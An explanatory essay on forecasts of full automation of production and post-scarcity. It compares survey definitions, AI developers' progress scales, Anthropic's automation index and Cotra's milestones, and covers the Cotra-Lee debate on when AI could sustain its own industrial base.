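# Forecasts of when production will be fully automated and whether scarcity will end

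## What full automation and post-scarcity mean

Production is fully automated when machines make goods, and the machines that make those goods, without human physical or mental labour. Post-scarcity means that most goods are so cheap that access to them no longer depends on having a job or an income. Some AI developers, researchers and commentators expect full automation within years or a few decades, and scarcity to end with it. Others expect full automation around the end of the century or later, or doubt that it would end scarcity. Much of this disagreement is about facts, but a good part of it arises because people use the same words for different events.

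The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives 2050 as the experts' median year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming AGI arrives this century. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts gave even odds that machines would be able to take over every occupation by 2098. If both dates are read as forecasts of when machines will be able to do all the work, they are about half a century apart.

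The two forecasts are for different events. The Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. AGI in this sense doesn't require robots, so it could arrive in 2050 with every bricklayer still at work. Many office workers could also still have their jobs, since a firm has little reason to replace a clerk with a system that costs five times as much. AI Impacts asked about both physical and non-physical work, and required the machines to be cheaper as well as better. Both dates could therefore turn out right, though the wording may not explain the whole gap between them, because the respondents also differ and AI Impacts collected its answers earlier, in December 2024.

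### From one task to all production

A task, such as checking an invoice or tightening a bolt, is the smallest unit of work that forecasters count. It is automated when a machine does it without a person's help. An occupation is a set of tasks, and a single task that is hard to automate can keep a person in the job, although the employer may need fewer people.

A company is fully automated when nobody works in it, even to repair the machines, deal with suppliers or decide what to make. It may still buy parts, electricity and transport from companies that employ people. Production as a whole is fully automated only when the mines, power plants, chip factories and machine shops also run without people and replace their own equipment as it wears out. Some forecasters describe AI systems that control such an industrial base as self-sufficient. A factory that runs at night with the lights off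 falls far short of full automation of production.

AGI, broadly, is AI that can do human cognitive work at a competitive cost, but no definition is generally accepted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), lists eight definitions in use. One requires only that AI match human performance in most economically valuable work, while another requires AI to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

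The surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues told one group of respondents that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told another group that full automation of labour (FAOL) has arrived once every occupation is "fully automatable", meaning that "machines could be built" to do the job better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work where being human is itself the qualification, such as jury service.

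FAOL and HLMI seem nearly equivalent. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation. Yet researchers expect FAOL decades later than HLMI. The survey that gave 2098 for FAOL gave 2042 for HLMI. Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and write that they cannot explain it. One possible explanation is the order of the questions. Respondents in the FAOL group first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. The HLMI group was not asked these preliminary questions, and only that group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* pools answers to the two questions from an earlier round of the survey and arrives at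 2073.

HLMI also varies in meaning. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a separate survey from 2019, it stands for *human*-level machine intelligence, defined as machines that do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Machines could meet this definition without outperforming people at some manual work, such as plumbing.

### What machines could do and what they do

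Grace and colleagues told both groups in their survey to "think feasibility, not adoption". The standard was even lower for single tasks. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), a task such as folding laundry counted as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it within a year, whether or not it chose to. Forecasts of this kind can therefore come true before any machine is doing the work.

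Sarma and colleagues write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording contradicts this. They disclose that language models wrote most of their report's prose. Still, the stages they describe are useful. A capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it. Then it enters widely used products and workflows, and later still it affects productivity, employment or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be correct.

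How long the delay lasts is debatable. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Electricity looks like the better guide for the production of goods, because people can use a chatbot on phones and computers they already own, but somebody has to build, ship and pay for each robot. Low wages can also delay automation. *Viewpoint* (2018), an essay on AI and labour, points to jobs in mining and textiles that machines could do but where wages are so low that replacing workers is pointless.

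Automation of physical work also lags behind that of cognitive work for a reason unrelated to adoption. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines struggle with things people find easy, such as walking over rubble or picking up a sock, but do well at things people find hard, such as chess. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds the paradox into a small growth model with one cognitive and one physical task. Machines take over a task once the economy has enough computing power to replace all the human hours spent on it, and an hour of physical work takes far more computation to replace. With illustrative numbers, machines take over the cognitive task after about 11.5 years and the physical one after about 92. For most of the eighty years in between, labour still earns about half of all income. The length of the gap follows directly from the assumed computing requirements,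 so it is not a forecast, but the model shows how people could still be doing the physical work long after AGI arrives.

### Two senses of post-scarcity

Economists call a good scarce when supplying more of it means giving up something else. A good can be scarce even if its price is zero. A bakery's free samples, for example, still take flour and a worker's time to make.

In the weak sense, post-scarcity means that everyone can have food, clothing, shelter, energy and ordinary medicine for almost nothing, while other things still have prices. Societies can meet this standard to different degrees. In the strong sense, it means that price doesn't ration any good. The obstacle is that machines can't increase the supply of some things, such as sites for houses overlooking a particular bay. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes a future in which information, design and analysis cost very little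 to produce, but land, energy, physical resources and human time remain limited.

Writers on AI often prefer the phrase "radical abundance", which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has used for the world after AGI. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) takes the phrase to mean that goods and services might become extremely cheap, which is close to the weak sense of post-scarcity. The paper warns that the extra consumption could lead to ecological collapse.

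Full automation does not guarantee post-scarcity in either sense. It removes wages from the cost of a good, but the price still includes materials, energy, land and whatever the owner of the machines can charge. It also removes people's wages, and someone with no income cannot buy even very cheap goods. The dates of full automation and the end of scarcity are therefore separate forecasts, and a forecaster who gives one date for both needs to explain why they would coincide.

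### Medians, probabilities and conditions

A median forecast gives the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened. The researchers' median forecast for HLMI, for example, is 2042, though a typical respondent did not necessarily write down that year. In the 2023 round, AI Impacts collected three pairs of years and probabilities from each person, fitted a curve to each set, averaged the curves and found the year at which the average crossed 50%.

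A forecast can instead fix the year and estimate the probability. In that same round, the respondents' combined forecast gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027. The median can still be decades later, but the 10% estimate may matter more to someone who has to prepare for an early arrival.

A conditional forecast, such as the 2050 date for AGI, assumes that something else happens first. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panel members would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly 40% (80% times 50%) and does not reach 50% until the late 2050s, so quoting 2050 without the condition overstates the panel's confidence. These unconditional figures are approximate because medians taken across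 a panel need not multiply exactly.

Economic forecasts are often conditional. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War in the fastest scenarios for AI progress put to a group of experts. The estimate does not address whether AI will advance that fast.

### From growth rates to doubling times

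Forecasts of an automated economy express growth as either a yearly rate or a doubling time. A quantity that grows by a fraction *g* each year doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years, starting from 1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% | about 28 years | 1.3 |
| 18% | about 4.2 years | 5.2 |
| 30% | about 2.6 years | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024 |

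Dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives a good estimate of the doubling time in the top row but a poor one in the bottom row, where it gives about eight months. Economists often set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% a year. A doubling time of six months means growth of 300% a year.

The meaning of a doubling time also depends on what is doubling. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) separates the expansion of physical industry (factories, buildings, manufactured goods) from growth in gross domestic product, partly because new kinds of products make GDP hard to interpret. The paper also explains why doubling times might shrink. Twice as many factories would make twice as many goods at the same efficiency, and more than twice as many if the larger population of AI systems improved efficiency at all. People call this accelerating growth an industrial explosion.

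### What a forecast of a few years has to assume

Anyone who expects full automation of production within a few years has to assume five things: capable AI, capable robots, enough of those robots, quick adoption, and very few tasks that stay with people. If each had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, all five together would have a chance of about 33%. Such calculations are easy to misuse, because meeting one assumption makes others more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests, for example, that advanced AI could design the robots and manage the human workers who build them. But a forecaster who argues only for capable AI still has to justify the other four assumptions.

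The assumption that AI will be capable gets most of the attention, and people disagree widely about it. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic, found that more than half of Anthropic's staff think AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, compared with 5% of American workers.

Software that can draft a contract does not give a robot the hands, balance and reliability it needs to work in places that weren't designed for robots. Building enough robots would also take time. Going from a million general-purpose robots to a billion would take about ten years if the number doubled every year, and about 26 years if it grew by 30% a year. Even if a perfect robot were unveiled tomorrow, robots would still be many years from doing the world's physical work, unless factories could double their output several times a year.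 Adoption would also depend on wages, law, and whether owners were willing to replace equipment that still works.

A bottleneck task is one that people still have to do and that limits total output, however cheap everything else becomes. If a product takes 100 hours of work and machines can do 95 of them at no cost, moving the whole workforce into the five hours that require people can raise output at most twentyfold. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes this case for cognitive work, in which people crowd into the essential tasks that AI cannot do and earn high wages, but those tasks limit total output. If AI learns those tasks too, the paper forecasts that growth will accelerate until physical capital becomes the new bottleneck, after which the pace will depend on how fast machines can build more machines.

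## The scales developers use to grade their own progress

Several AI developers keep a staged scale, a list of stages on the way to general AI, and occasionally announce which stage they have reached. A forecast of full automation within a few years rests on five assumptions, and these scales mostly concern one of them, that AI will be capable enough. None of the main scales supports treating its top stage as the end of human work, though some make it clearer what a developer is claiming.

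### OpenAI's five levels

In July 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, showed its staff a five-level scale. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Scale Ranks Progress Toward 'Human-Level' Problem Solving* (2024), the company also planned to show it to investors and other outsiders.

| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Chatbots | Converse in ordinary language |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools |
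| 3 | Agents | Take actions for a user over several days |
| 4 | Innovators | Help to invent things |
| 5 | Organizations | Do the work of an organization |

Reports define level 4 differently. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI*, which follows an OpenAI document, defines it as AI that can "aid in invention", while The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes systems that make new inventions themselves. The difference matters because a good search engine arguably aids in invention already.

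OpenAI's executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. In September 2024, after OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, chief executive Sam Altman said the company had reached level 2. Level 3 is harder to date. The Decoder reported that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, expected in 2024 that reliable agents would not arrive until GPT-6, two model generations later. By August 2026, OpenAI's own researchers were using agents throughout the day. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Whether such agents qualify for level 3 depends on how much help the level allows, and the published definition doesn't give a figure.

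Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, an article for Fortune, asked where AGI fits on the scale, since none of the five levels mentions it. OpenAI's stated mission is to make sure that AGI benefits humanity, and it defines AGI as an autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. AGI could be level 4, level 5, or a level 6 still to come. The Decoder equates it with level 5.

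Goldman suspected that the vagueness suited OpenAI. The word AGI alarms people, and at the time it had commercial consequences, because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft excluded from Microsoft's licence any system that OpenAI's board judged to be AGI. Goldman was guessing at the company's motives, but the clause did give OpenAI a reason to keep that decision in its own hands. Axios complained that "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to specify as AGI, so OpenAI might just be moving its "hand-waving" from one set of words to another.

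Some critics also object that the upper levels go well beyond human level, since no single person can do the work of a large organization. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many domains, and one of the forms he describes consists of many lesser minds working together. An AI that did all the work of a car manufacturer's head office would seem to qualify. But a three-person bookkeeping firm is also an organization, and an AI could replace it without being superintelligent. OpenAI's one-line definition covers both cases, and this vagueness is a worse problem than the name.

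### Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI

Researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a different scale in November 2023. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a paper better known as "Levels of AGI", separate how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. A system is either narrow or general, and it also has a level of performance:

| Level | Performance on most tasks in the system's range |
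| --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | Not applicable (a pocket calculator, for instance) |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4: Exceptional ("Virtuoso" in early versions) | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human |

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, is a narrow system at level 4. The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate people. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that ChatGPT and its rivals wrote short essays and simple code at level 2 but were still at level 1 in most tasks, including mathematics. That made them level 1 overall, or "Emerging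 AGI".

A system's grade depends on what "most" means. Suppose a system reaches the 95th percentile on 60 tasks out of 100 and performs like a beginner on the other 40. It is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging AGI if "most" means 90%, the share that the Forecasting Research Institute uses in its definition of AGI. The grade also depends on which 100 tasks the testers choose. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that unambiguous grades will require a standard set of tests.

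The two companies' scales don't line up either. Morris and colleagues place OpenAI's definition of AGI at their level 4, a system that outperforms 99 in 100 skilled workers. They think many other definitions best match level 2, a system that equals the median skilled worker. A company that announces AGI might therefore mean either kind of system.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of competing definitions, gives *Levels of AGI* high marks for making generality explicit and for grading autonomy separately. (Axios had claimed that neither company's scale allowed for autonomous systems, but DeepMind's does.) The audit gives only partial marks for the thresholds, which need further specification, and for revision, because there is no fixed procedure for changing the levels or tests. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that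 the scale treats every system as either narrow or general. They propose five grades of generality, based on how many tasks a system has mastered and how varied the tasks are.

DeepMind returned to the problem in March 2026, when Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) complained in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* that no clear framework exists for measuring such progress. Three of them, including Morris, had also written "Levels of AGI", so this looks like an admission that the levels had not provided one. The new framework compares AI with people on separate cognitive abilities. Endigest, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, lists ten of them, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give tasks for these abilities to an AI and a representative sample of people, then see where the AI falls in the human distribution. The results would form a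 profile of the AI's strengths and weaknesses. Many of the tests did not yet exist, and Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a public competition to build them.

### Stages with dates

If a scale's levels have no dates, readers can't use it to judge whether progress is late. Altman gave dates for some stages in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity". He wrote that agents that do real cognitive work had arrived that year, systems that can work out new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and robots that can do tasks in the real world might arrive in 2027. The first two stages are roughly levels 3 and 4 of OpenAI's scale, which has no level for robots.

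Altman also considered what would happen if people built the first million humanoid robots in the ordinary way, and those robots then ran the whole supply chain, from mines to factories, to build more robots. That would come close to full automation of production. He gave no date for this, and robots that can do some real-world tasks in 2027 would still fall far short of it.

OpenAI's firmest dates concern its own research. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set deadlines in October 2025 for an AI assistant that works at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and a stronger automated researcher by March 2028. OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first deadline. It defines a research intern as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled person several days.

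Much of the evidence OpenAI published concerns how heavily its researchers use agents. In mid-August, agents in its research organization worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. Before June, they had worked less time than people. The median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Researchers also ran more experiments per person than at any time since January 2025, although OpenAI notes that its supply of computing power had grown too.

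None of these figures directly measures research ability. eWeek points out that the 3.1 days measure how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Eight hours spent on a useless experiment add as much to the total as eight hours that lead to a discovery. The success figures are more informative. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but most successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed human help, and the definition of an intern includes tasks that take days. OpenAI does not state what success rate an intern must have or how much help it may receive. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) observes that the company set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

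However, the claim is fairly modest, and OpenAI supplied most of the evidence against a bolder one. It reports that very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and that people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The goal for 2028 is larger and less clear. Heaven (2026) reports in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". OpenAI's own post describes an automated researcher that works under human supervision. In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, goes further and puts the chance at over 60% that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement.

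Clark argues that AI advances mainly through unglamorous engineering, in which researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. He thinks AI can already automate much of this engineering, perhaps all of it. He is less sure that AI can supply new ideas, and some of his own evidence gives reason for caution. In one test, AI systems had to improve small language models by further training. By April 2026 the best of these systems scored 25% to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human researchers had trained. In another project, mathematicians used a Google model on about 700 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. They obtained 13 solutions and considered one of them interesting. Clark's answer is that AI may be able to improve itself without radical ideas, though it may need them to do so quickly. That seems plausible, but it leaves the speed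 of progress uncertain, and any forecast for 2028 depends on that speed.

Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, suggested that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is OpenAI's "new AGI". He has a point, since OpenAI now reports in some detail on its progress toward self-improvement. OpenAI also admits it doesn't yet know how to get there safely. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company's chief scientist has said he hopes the industry slows down. If it does, the 2028 date may slip for reasons unrelated to what AI can do.

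### Anthropic's automation index

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, grades its research one task at a time. The scale comes from Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks, such as watching a training run for faults, and rates how far AI has automated each one:

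| Rating | Part that AI plays |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Marginal: occasional help with lookups or polishing text |
| 2 | Assists: speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly drives |
| 3 | Collaborates: does large chunks under close direction |
| 4 | Leads: does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises |
| 5 | Autonomous: does the whole task with little or no human involvement |

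In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that more than 90% of the work was at level 3 or higher and none was at level 5. Even when Claude leads, at level 4, a person still asks for the work, corrects its course and approves the result, much as a manager does with a capable employee.

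Anthropic's method is more systematic than a staff survey. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese press report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from a sample of its internal records from July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

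Anthropic therefore used its own product to judge how much work that product does. A Claude model might overrate Claude's contribution, or take a confident message in the records at face value. A bias that stayed the same from February to August would distort the 26% figure more than the direction of change. Epoch AI calls even its own ratings "quite subjective".

The underlying change may also have been more gradual than the rise from under 1% to 26% suggests. Suppose AI does 45% of the work on each of 100 tasks in February and 55% in August, and a rater decides that AI leads a task once it does more than half. The share of tasks that AI leads jumps from zero to 100%, although AI's contribution has grown by only ten percentage points. Many of Anthropic's tasks may have been just below the threshold in February. The index could also understate later change if it stays at level 4 while AI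 needs less and less supervision.

The 26% figure also doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If it were a share of staff hours, and those hours fell to zero while all other work took as long as before, the same staff could do about 1.35 times as much work (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude also speeds up tasks that it doesn't lead, which would raise the 1.35 estimate, and supervising it takes time, which would lower it. The index can't be used to determine which effect is larger.

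Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's self-assessments before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of the company's February 2026 risk report. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questions the use of a staff survey, because people find it hard to give calibrated answers. The index at least starts from work records. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from other organizations and give them access comparable to that of its employees, according to Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, adds that they will monitor key metrics. If these evaluators can repeat the ratings with another company's model, or with people, the index will be much more credible.

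### Order, distance and pass marks

The levels are ranked, but the distances between them aren't measured. OpenAI says it moved from the edge of level 2 to level 2 in about two months of 2024, but one can't infer from this how long the move from level 4 to level 5 will take. Morris and colleagues warn that progress between their levels may be nonlinear, and that an AI able to learn new skills might reach the next level especially quickly. A forecaster who draws a straight line through the dates of levels 1, 2 and 3 is assuming without evidence that the levels are equally spaced.

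Even the order of the levels on OpenAI's scale is doubtful. Many taxi firms and grocery shops operate without anyone who has a doctorate or invents anything, so an AI might be able to run one, and thus do the work of an organization, before it can innovate. It might also help to invent a drug before anyone can trust it to act alone for several days. The five levels describe different uses of AI, so developers could reach them in several orders. DeepMind's performance levels avoid this problem because a system at the 90th percentile has necessarily passed the 50th.

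Scales can have measurable pass marks. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025), named after a scale that ranks civilizations by their energy use, sets numerical conditions for each level. To count as "Self-Improving AI", for example, a system must show measured improvement in at least one domain for at least seven days in a row, among other conditions. It isn't obvious why seven days is the right number, but even if the threshold is wrong, people can see when a developer fails to meet it, which is hard with "human-level problem-solving".

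Organizations that don't develop AI can also grade its progress. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has drawn up scales that divide AI capabilities into levels. Its language scale covers six dimensions, including the number of languages and the ability to reason and learn. The OECD has no model of its own to promote, but as an outsider it can't see the unreleased systems and internal work that OpenAI and Anthropic are now reporting on.

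### The case for staged scales

Despite these faults, using a scale is often better than having none. Without intermediate levels, people argue about whether AGI has arrived, with each side using its own definition. Morris and colleagues modelled their levels on those for driving automation because these had let regulators and carmakers discuss policy and progress in shared terms. They want each level of AGI to come with its own tests, a list of risks and a suitable form of human supervision. A car that needs a driver's constant attention calls for different rules from one that doesn't, whether or not engineers ever build a car that can drive anywhere.

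Changes below the top level can also matter a lot. METR criticized Anthropic's risk report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. A scale that only distinguishes automated from not automated would miss that speedup, while Anthropic's index, though rough, would capture at least some of it.

Thresholds are also useful in policy. IFP, an American think tank, proposes that governments specify in advance which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks. Companies that crossed a threshold would then face incentives to move computing power and staff to other work, such as applying existing AI. Such a rule needs stages that people can check, and these are easier to agree on before anyone has reached them.

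Dated stages are also useful because they expose a developer to embarrassment if it misses one. OpenAI named a month for its research intern nearly a year ahead, and critics then compared the result with the promise. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) argues that AGI should not be the field's guiding goal. If that is right, even a better scale for progress toward AGI would measure progress toward the wrong goal.

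### From office work to mines and factories

An AI at the top of OpenAI's scale could do the work of an organization. Many organizations consist almost entirely of people at desks, so an AI could meet this definition without automating physical labor. It might run an insurance company with no human staff, but a mining company it managed might still employ several thousand miners.

DeepMind's scale excludes physical work more explicitly. Morris and colleagues say physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required for AGI, partly because AI's physical abilities lag behind its cognitive ones. Like the surveys of AI researchers, their scale concerns what a system can do, whether or not anyone has put it to use. Anthropic's index is narrower still and covers only the company's own AI research. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic could all reach the top of their scales even if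 no robot could rewire an old house.

The developers recognize some of these limits. The Decoder describes one of the futures Anthropic has sketched, in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 while people keep control of the direction. This is close to OpenAI's level 5. Even inside Anthropic, where the work is digital, human review of code had already become the bottleneck. Clark expects similar delays wherever fast digital work meets the slow physical world, such as in drug trials.

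AI that automates AI research could help design better robots, which is the strongest reason to think that progress on the developers' scales will eventually affect factories. How quickly that happens depends on materials, construction and testing as well as intelligence. Some forecasters, including Ajeya Cotra, therefore set a separate milestone for AI that can sustain its own industrial base without people.

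## Forecasts built from milestones

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, judges how far machines have taken over a sector by asking how much its output would fall if nobody could work in it. Farming would lose all its output, because tractors and combine harvesters need people to operate them. In a 2026 post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that the loss is and always has been 100% in every major sector. A smaller loss in any of them would be a first, and she bases three milestones on this idea.

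Call the share of output lost without people *h*, and the share lost without machines *m*.

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adequacy | *h* is below 100% | Machines alone produce something, however slowly |
| Parity | *h* is below *m* | Losing the machines hurts more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | *h* is below zero | Output rises when the people leave |

The two shares don't have to add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. In farming, *h* is 100%, and Cotra thinks *m* is probably well over 90%.

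Parity is therefore a weaker condition than it sounds. Suppose a laboratory makes 100 units of progress a year, but would make only 4 without its people and 2 without its AI. Then *h* is 96% and *m* is 98%, so the laboratory has reached parity, although nearly all of its progress would stop if its people left. Chess is an example of supremacy, because a person who teams up with a computer can do no better than accept its every move.

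In an earlier post, Cotra counted AI research as fully automated once the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and slow down by less than 25%. She places this threshold somewhat beyond parity. She calls the 25% arbitrary and warns that anyone who expects powerful AI within a few years can double or triple their median forecast just by changing the definition.

Nobody will run the removal test, because a company has no reason to hand its research to AI systems that have only just become able to do it. Adequacy will therefore probably be reached without anyone noticing. Cotra thinks today's agents would get stuck within weeks if they had to do AI research alone, but she admits this isn't obvious. The result also depends on how long the people stay away, as a power station might run for a day without staff but fail within a month.

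### From AI research to AI production

Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, meaning chip factories, their equipment, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. She expects research adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Counting from 2026, that puts research parity around 2030 and supremacy around 2031. The last step is short because, at parity, AI would in effect add millions of researchers to a field that has thousands.

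Cotra gives less support for her forecast about production. She expects the AI this process produces to learn new skills from far less data than current systems need, including those needed for mining, electrical engineering and chip making. Reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to operate. She covers that step in one sentence, though it contains most of the difficulty in forecasting when machines will make all goods.

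If AI production reached supremacy, Cotra thinks people would be worse than useless at practically any physical task with a measurable result, because the AI supply chain requires such a wide range of skills. Machines could then presumably make everything people consume. Production adequacy implies much less, because machines could just manage to keep up a supply of chips and electricity without being able to bake bread or mend shoes.

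### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

Production adequacy is close to what Cotra calls self-sufficient AI, a population of AI systems with enough factories, mines, power plants and robots to keep growing if every human died. The systems would have to repair whatever broke, dig up quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips. Cotra proposed the milestone in January 2026, after the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 basically was AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Planned Obsolescence rejects that claim. In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) calls arguments about whether a model is AGI unproductive and thinks self-sufficiency is plausible within five to ten years.

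The journalist Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, thinks this is far too soon. He and Cotra debated the date in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra put the chance that it happens within 10 years at more than half. Lee put the chance within 20 years at less than 10%, with a median of 50 years and a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra leans toward blaming the software. If she is right, better software would make existing designs useful, and the remaining problem would be to build enough of them. Lee also blames the hardware. A human hand has a great many touch sensors and can pick up an egg without crushing it, while robots are better at dancing, which needs less delicate control of force. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned the common reply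 that other sensors might make up for robots' lack of humanlike touch, just as lidar and radar make up for self-driving cars' lack of humanlike vision.

Cotra asked whether one should simply extrapolate if everyone agreed that robot bodies were good enough and production doubled every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing costs tend to follow predictable curves once growth has started. The timeline seems to depend as much on how many robots are needed as on the growth rate. If production starts at 10,000 a year and doubles annually, it will total about 10 million robots after ten years. Cotra thinks an AI civilization of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so ten years could be enough on her assumptions. Lee has in mind 100 million or a billion robots, which would take about 13 or 17 years at the same pace.

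Those totals assume that no robot wears out, but durability is Lee's other main worry. A human body can work for decades in many kinds of places. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days. Even if each robot lasted a year, only about 5 million of the 10 million would still be working at the end of the decade. Lee concedes that cheap, reliable robots with bad hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. But he expects it to take 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of robots.

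Lee bases this partly on a visit he made to George Mason University six years before the debate, to see the delivery robots of a company called Starship. They were simple boxes on wheels that brought people lunch. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since, but its robots aren't everywhere. Lee says he can't tell exactly why, though he suspects maintenance and thin profits. The example shows that a working robot can take many years to spread, but I would not put much weight on it alone, because a robot that helped relieve a shortage of AI chips could earn far more than one that delivers sandwiches.

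Chip making also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry vanishes but leaves the machines and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of specialists in Taiwan know which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge beforehand because it is profitable, and that AI may become good enough at learning to recover the rest by trial and error. Lee's thought experiment is most troubling if the specialists disappear before AI has learned from them, but Cotra's forecast assumes that they will work alongside AI for years.

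Lee doubted that automating these workers would pay off, since a chip factory without staff would save some salaries but might not run much faster. Cotra answered that the gain would come from building more factories. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, isn't expanding fast enough to meet the demand she expects within a year or two. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that scarce expertise limits their number more than routine physical work does.

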